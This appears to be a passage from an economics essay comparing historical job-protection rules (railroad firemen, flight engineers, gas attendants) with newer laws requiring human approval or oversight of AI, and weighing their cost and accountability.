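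By 1960 diesels had replaced steam almost everywhere, and the agreement covered nearly every train. In 1962 a presidential commission recommended gradually eliminating more than 40,000 firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines, according to Time's *Railroads*. The railroads claimed that unnecessary jobs of all kinds cost them $500 million a year.

The union argued that firemen kept trains safe by watching the left side of the track, passing signals to the engineer and fixing faults. Emergency Board No. 154 (1963) noted that the railroads agreed most of this work was necessary, but argued that it didn't need a separate person because the rest of the crew could do it along with their own work.

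After the talks failed, Congress imposed binding arbitration, which *Time* called the first it had ever ordered in peacetime. In November 1963 the arbitrators let the railroads eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs on freight and yard trains. The railroads cut 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in severance, or $2,000 for each job, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co.* (1968). The railroads found comparable jobs for only 1,200 firemen, but firemen with more than ten years' active service could stay until they retired.

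The law had helped the firemen keep their jobs until then. Under the Railway Labor Act, existing work rules stay in force until the two sides have finished a long bargaining procedure, so the side that benefits from the current rules can wait. After the arbitrators' award expired in 1966, the same principle worked against the firemen. The union argued that the old crews should return, but the D.C. Circuit held that the smaller crews were now the existing rule.

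About 5,000 firemen were left in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. By then the union had another argument, that railroads needed firemen because engineers came from their ranks. Catalini and colleagues now fear that AI will cause the same problem by removing the junior jobs that train senior workers, which they call the Missing Junior Loop. Emergency Board No. 208 was not persuaded by the union and recommended filling engineers' jobs from the rest of the train crew and letting the fireman's job disappear as people left.

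The railroads had paid the firemen's wages and passed on as much of the cost as they could to customers, but by 1985 many of those customers were switching to trucks. The panel cited this competition as a reason to act, and most of the firemen's fellow workers seem to have agreed. The union's other groups, including the conductors and brakemen, had accepted a deal that sent the firemen's jobs to arbitration. The firemen's committees rejected it by 46 votes to 43.

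Competition from trucks continued to shrink train crews. In 1991, Burlington Northern and the union agreed to run some trains with just an engineer and a conductor so the railroad could compete better with trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Union Agrees to Smaller Crews* (1991). Trains' *UP, union reach agreement to maintain two-person crews on much of railroad* reports that Union Pacific later wanted to test moving conductors from the train to the ground but agreed to keep two-person crews on much of its network.

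### The third seat in the cockpit

Many early jet airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Boeing intended the 737 for two pilots. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 but flew the model with a crew of three until 1981 because pilots' unions opposed two-person crews, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

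According to *How Many Pilots?*, a short history of the dispute, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) claimed that three pilots were safer than two, but not that two were unsafe in a cockpit designed for two. This argument is hard to refute, but it would also justify a fourth pilot. ALPA says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that an extra crew member helps if a pilot falls ill, or when the workload jumps because instruments fail or the plane has to abandon a landing.

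If an airline needed five crews to keep one plane flying, an unnecessary third cockpit seat on 100 planes supported 500 jobs. Airlines paid these workers, and until 1978 passengers had little choice but to cover the cost, because the federal government set fares. After that, airlines could compete on price, and those with smaller crews had an advantage.

The dispute ended much faster than the firemen's. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force as part of a deal that prevented a pilots' walkout. Four months later, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) concluded that two people could fly the new DC-9-80 safely, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Eastern Air Lines had agreed under union pressure to keep the third seat on the Boeing 757, but the plane entered service with two pilots.

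Flight engineers kept their jobs on older planes such as the Boeing 727, whose cockpits were designed for a crew of three. Those jobs disappeared as airlines retired the planes over a few decades. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) now argues against airliners with a single pilot.

### Pumping gas in New Jersey

In the 1940s a New Jersey gas station let drivers fill their own tanks at a lower price. Larger competitors petitioned the state to ban this, citing safety and jobs, and the ban took effect in 1949, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026). Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951. Its legislators also cited the difficulty elderly and disabled drivers would have pumping their own gas, according to the East Oregonian's *How will self-serve gas stations impact Oregonians?* (2023).

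Most state bans on self-service gasoline did not last. In 1968, 23 states had one, but by 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon did, according to Johnson and Romeo (2000).

The Knee Center estimates that New Jersey has about 7,000 attendants, earning around $16 an hour. Federal data support that headcount. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* counts 9,820 people in New Jersey who fuel and service cars and boats. At the national rate, a state with as many total jobs would have about 2,800, so the ban accounts for roughly 7,000. The same calculation gives about 5,700 for Oregon.

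Fewer jobs than that would disappear if New Jersey ended its ban, because self-service stations still need cashiers. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service stations between 1977 and 1992. If this held in New Jersey, the net loss would be about 1,800 jobs. The loss may be larger, since drivers can now pay at the pump.

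Drivers pay for bans on self-service gas through higher prices. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans in New Jersey and Oregon raised stations' margins by three to five cents a gallon but did little to protect small stations, which was one of their stated purposes. The Knee Regulatory Research Center expects repeal in New Jersey to lower prices by about 4.4 cents a gallon. If the state's drivers buy four billion gallons a year, the ban costs them $176 million a year, or $25,000 for each attendant. The cost is closer to $100,000 for each job that repeal would actually eliminate.

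Even so, the self-service ban costs a driver who buys 500 gallons a year only $22, and somebody else fills the tank. In a Rutgers poll, 73% of New Jersey residents said they didn't want to pump their own gas, according to News 12 (2023). When legislators tried to end the ban in 2015, the state Senate president's opposition was enough to stop them, Fortune (2023) reports. Voters are less likely to notice the ban's other drawbacks. In *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, the radio host Deminski (2026) blames it for keeping a large chain of travel stops out of the state.

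Oregon loosened its ban on self-service gas in stages. In 2015 it allowed drivers in small counties to fill their own tanks at night, and two years later it let them do so at any hour. Their experience tested the argument that self-service is unsafe. In the 2023 debate on a wider repeal, a state senator named Knopp said, "I have yet to light myself on fire." The new law lets stations elsewhere make up to half their pumps self-service but forbids them to charge less at those pumps, according to the Missoula Current's *Self-serve gas comes to Oregon's big cities*. Drivers therefore save no money by pumping their own gas, which protects the remaining attendants' jobs.

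### Doing the work, approving it or answering for it

The rules for firemen, flight engineers and gas attendants required a person to be there and do the work. Many newer laws on AI only require a person to approve what a machine has done or take responsibility for it, which takes far fewer people.

| What the law requires of a person | Example | Jobs it would sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | A driver in each of Waymo's 3,000 cars | About 5,000 |
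| Approving each decision | A doctor spends ten minutes on each refusal by a private Medicare plan | About 270 |
| Approving each decision | The doctor spends 1.2 seconds on each | Less than one |
| Answering for a system | Each of 50,000 European organizations gives one person the role half-time | 25,000, or about one in 8,000 EU jobs |

California's legislature passed similar bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The United States has about 2.2 million heavy truck drivers, so a national rule like this could protect more jobs than any other law discussed here. But a company that must pay a driver anyway has little reason to buy a self-driving system, so the rule would protect jobs mainly by keeping conventional trucks in use.

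Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but AI may not conduct therapy, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. If Illinois has its proportional share of the roughly 480,000 mental health and addiction counselors in the United States, the law could protect at most about 18,000 jobs. It probably sustains few so far, because most people who see a counselor would do so without the law.

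Rules that require a human decision are common in health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, though insurers can still let software approve requests. Federal rules already require a similar review from Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. These plans received almost 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and refused 3.2 million in full or in part, according to KFF, a health research organization. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing the refusals would take about 270 full-time doctors, and reviewing every request would take about 4,200.

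A law can more easily require a person to sign a decision than to consider it carefully. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, one doctor working half-time could sign all 3.2 million refusals.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, must be able to understand the systems' limits, overrule them and stop them. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with enough training and authority. Neither article requires a person to look at every decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone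 acts on it.

Under the Act's original text, Article 14 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The table's figure of 50,000 organizations is a guess. But the number of overseers depends on how many organizations use these systems, not on how many decisions the systems make, so these jobs need not grow in number as AI does more work.

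### Does accountability need a person?

The best argument for requiring a human signature is that a person can lose a license, pay damages or go to prison, and so, unlike a machine, has a reason to be careful. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment may also want someone who can explain the decision and change it.

Personal liability can limit how much one person approves. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 scans, and one mistake in 50 leads to a claim of $500,000. The expected cost is $10 a scan, so a doctor who bears it should refuse to sign for less. That doctor will probably look at each scan carefully, or at least decline to sign 100,000 a year. But if the hospital agrees to cover all claims, the doctor can sign as fast as the hospital likes. And if the AI comes to make a tenth as many mistakes, the expected cost falls to $1 a scan, so even a liable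 doctor can sign large numbers cheaply.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warns that a person kept in an automated system may be there mainly to take the blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but the automation had also given them little practice and little warning.

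Something similar happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving. They also criticized the company's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. They accused her of watching a video on her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had real control, since she could have braked, but the job gave her almost nothing to do for long periods, and people are bad at staying alert under those conditions.

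The law can also hold the company accountable. Nobody sits in the driver's seat of a Waymo, but an injured person can still sue the firm. A company has more power to fix the software than an operator does, so making it pay for mistakes will often prevent more harm than requiring a person to sign off. But company liability sustains fewer jobs, because a firm that pays for every mistake will hire human checkers only where they improve the results, and the medical trials suggest they often don't.

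Some decisions, such as criminal sentences, need a justification as well as a correct result, and a person who answers for them still adds something. This is a reason to give that person enough time, information and authority to disagree with the machine. Laws that require this would sustain many more jobs than laws that require only a person's name on the decision, but they would also cost more and be harder to enforce.

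### Competition from places without the rule

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas is hard to avoid, because most residents would have to drive a long way to fill their own tanks. It has not driven customers out of the state. New Jersey gas is cheaper than gas in New York or Pennsylvania, according to Fortune, and many drivers from those states cross the border to buy it. Railroad customers had an easier alternative once trucks could carry the same freight with a single driver.

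Driverless trucks could weaken a state's rule in the same way. Los Angeles is about 370 miles from Phoenix, and about 225 of those miles are in California. If California required a driver and Arizona did not, a truck leaving Phoenix could pick up a driver at the border and need one for only about 60% of the trip. Warehouses might also move to the Arizona side.

Services that people use online are harder still to protect. Illinois can fine a company that sells AI therapy, but a resident can describe their problems to a general chatbot that nobody advertises as a therapist. The EU has tried to close one such gap by applying its AI Act to foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' results, so a bank can't avoid oversight by moving its loan software abroad. But a European company that pays for human review must still compete with foreign firms for customers outside the EU, where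 the Act doesn't protect it.

Rules can also lose support as the group they protect shrinks. Firemen made up only about 5,000 of their union's 67,000 members in 1985, and the others wanted a deal. But workers today have far more political power than the handloom weavers, most of whom couldn't vote. If AI threatened many occupations at once, their members could form a much larger coalition than the firemen had.

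Protecting a large share of jobs by law would be much more expensive. New Jersey's gas station attendants hold about 0.17% of the state's jobs, and at $25,000 each they cost about $19 a year per resident. At the same rate, protecting a fifth of the state's jobs would cost each resident about $2,200 a year. Voters who are happy to pay a few cents a gallon for someone to pump their gas might not accept that, particularly if they could buy the same services more cheaply from another state or a chatbot.
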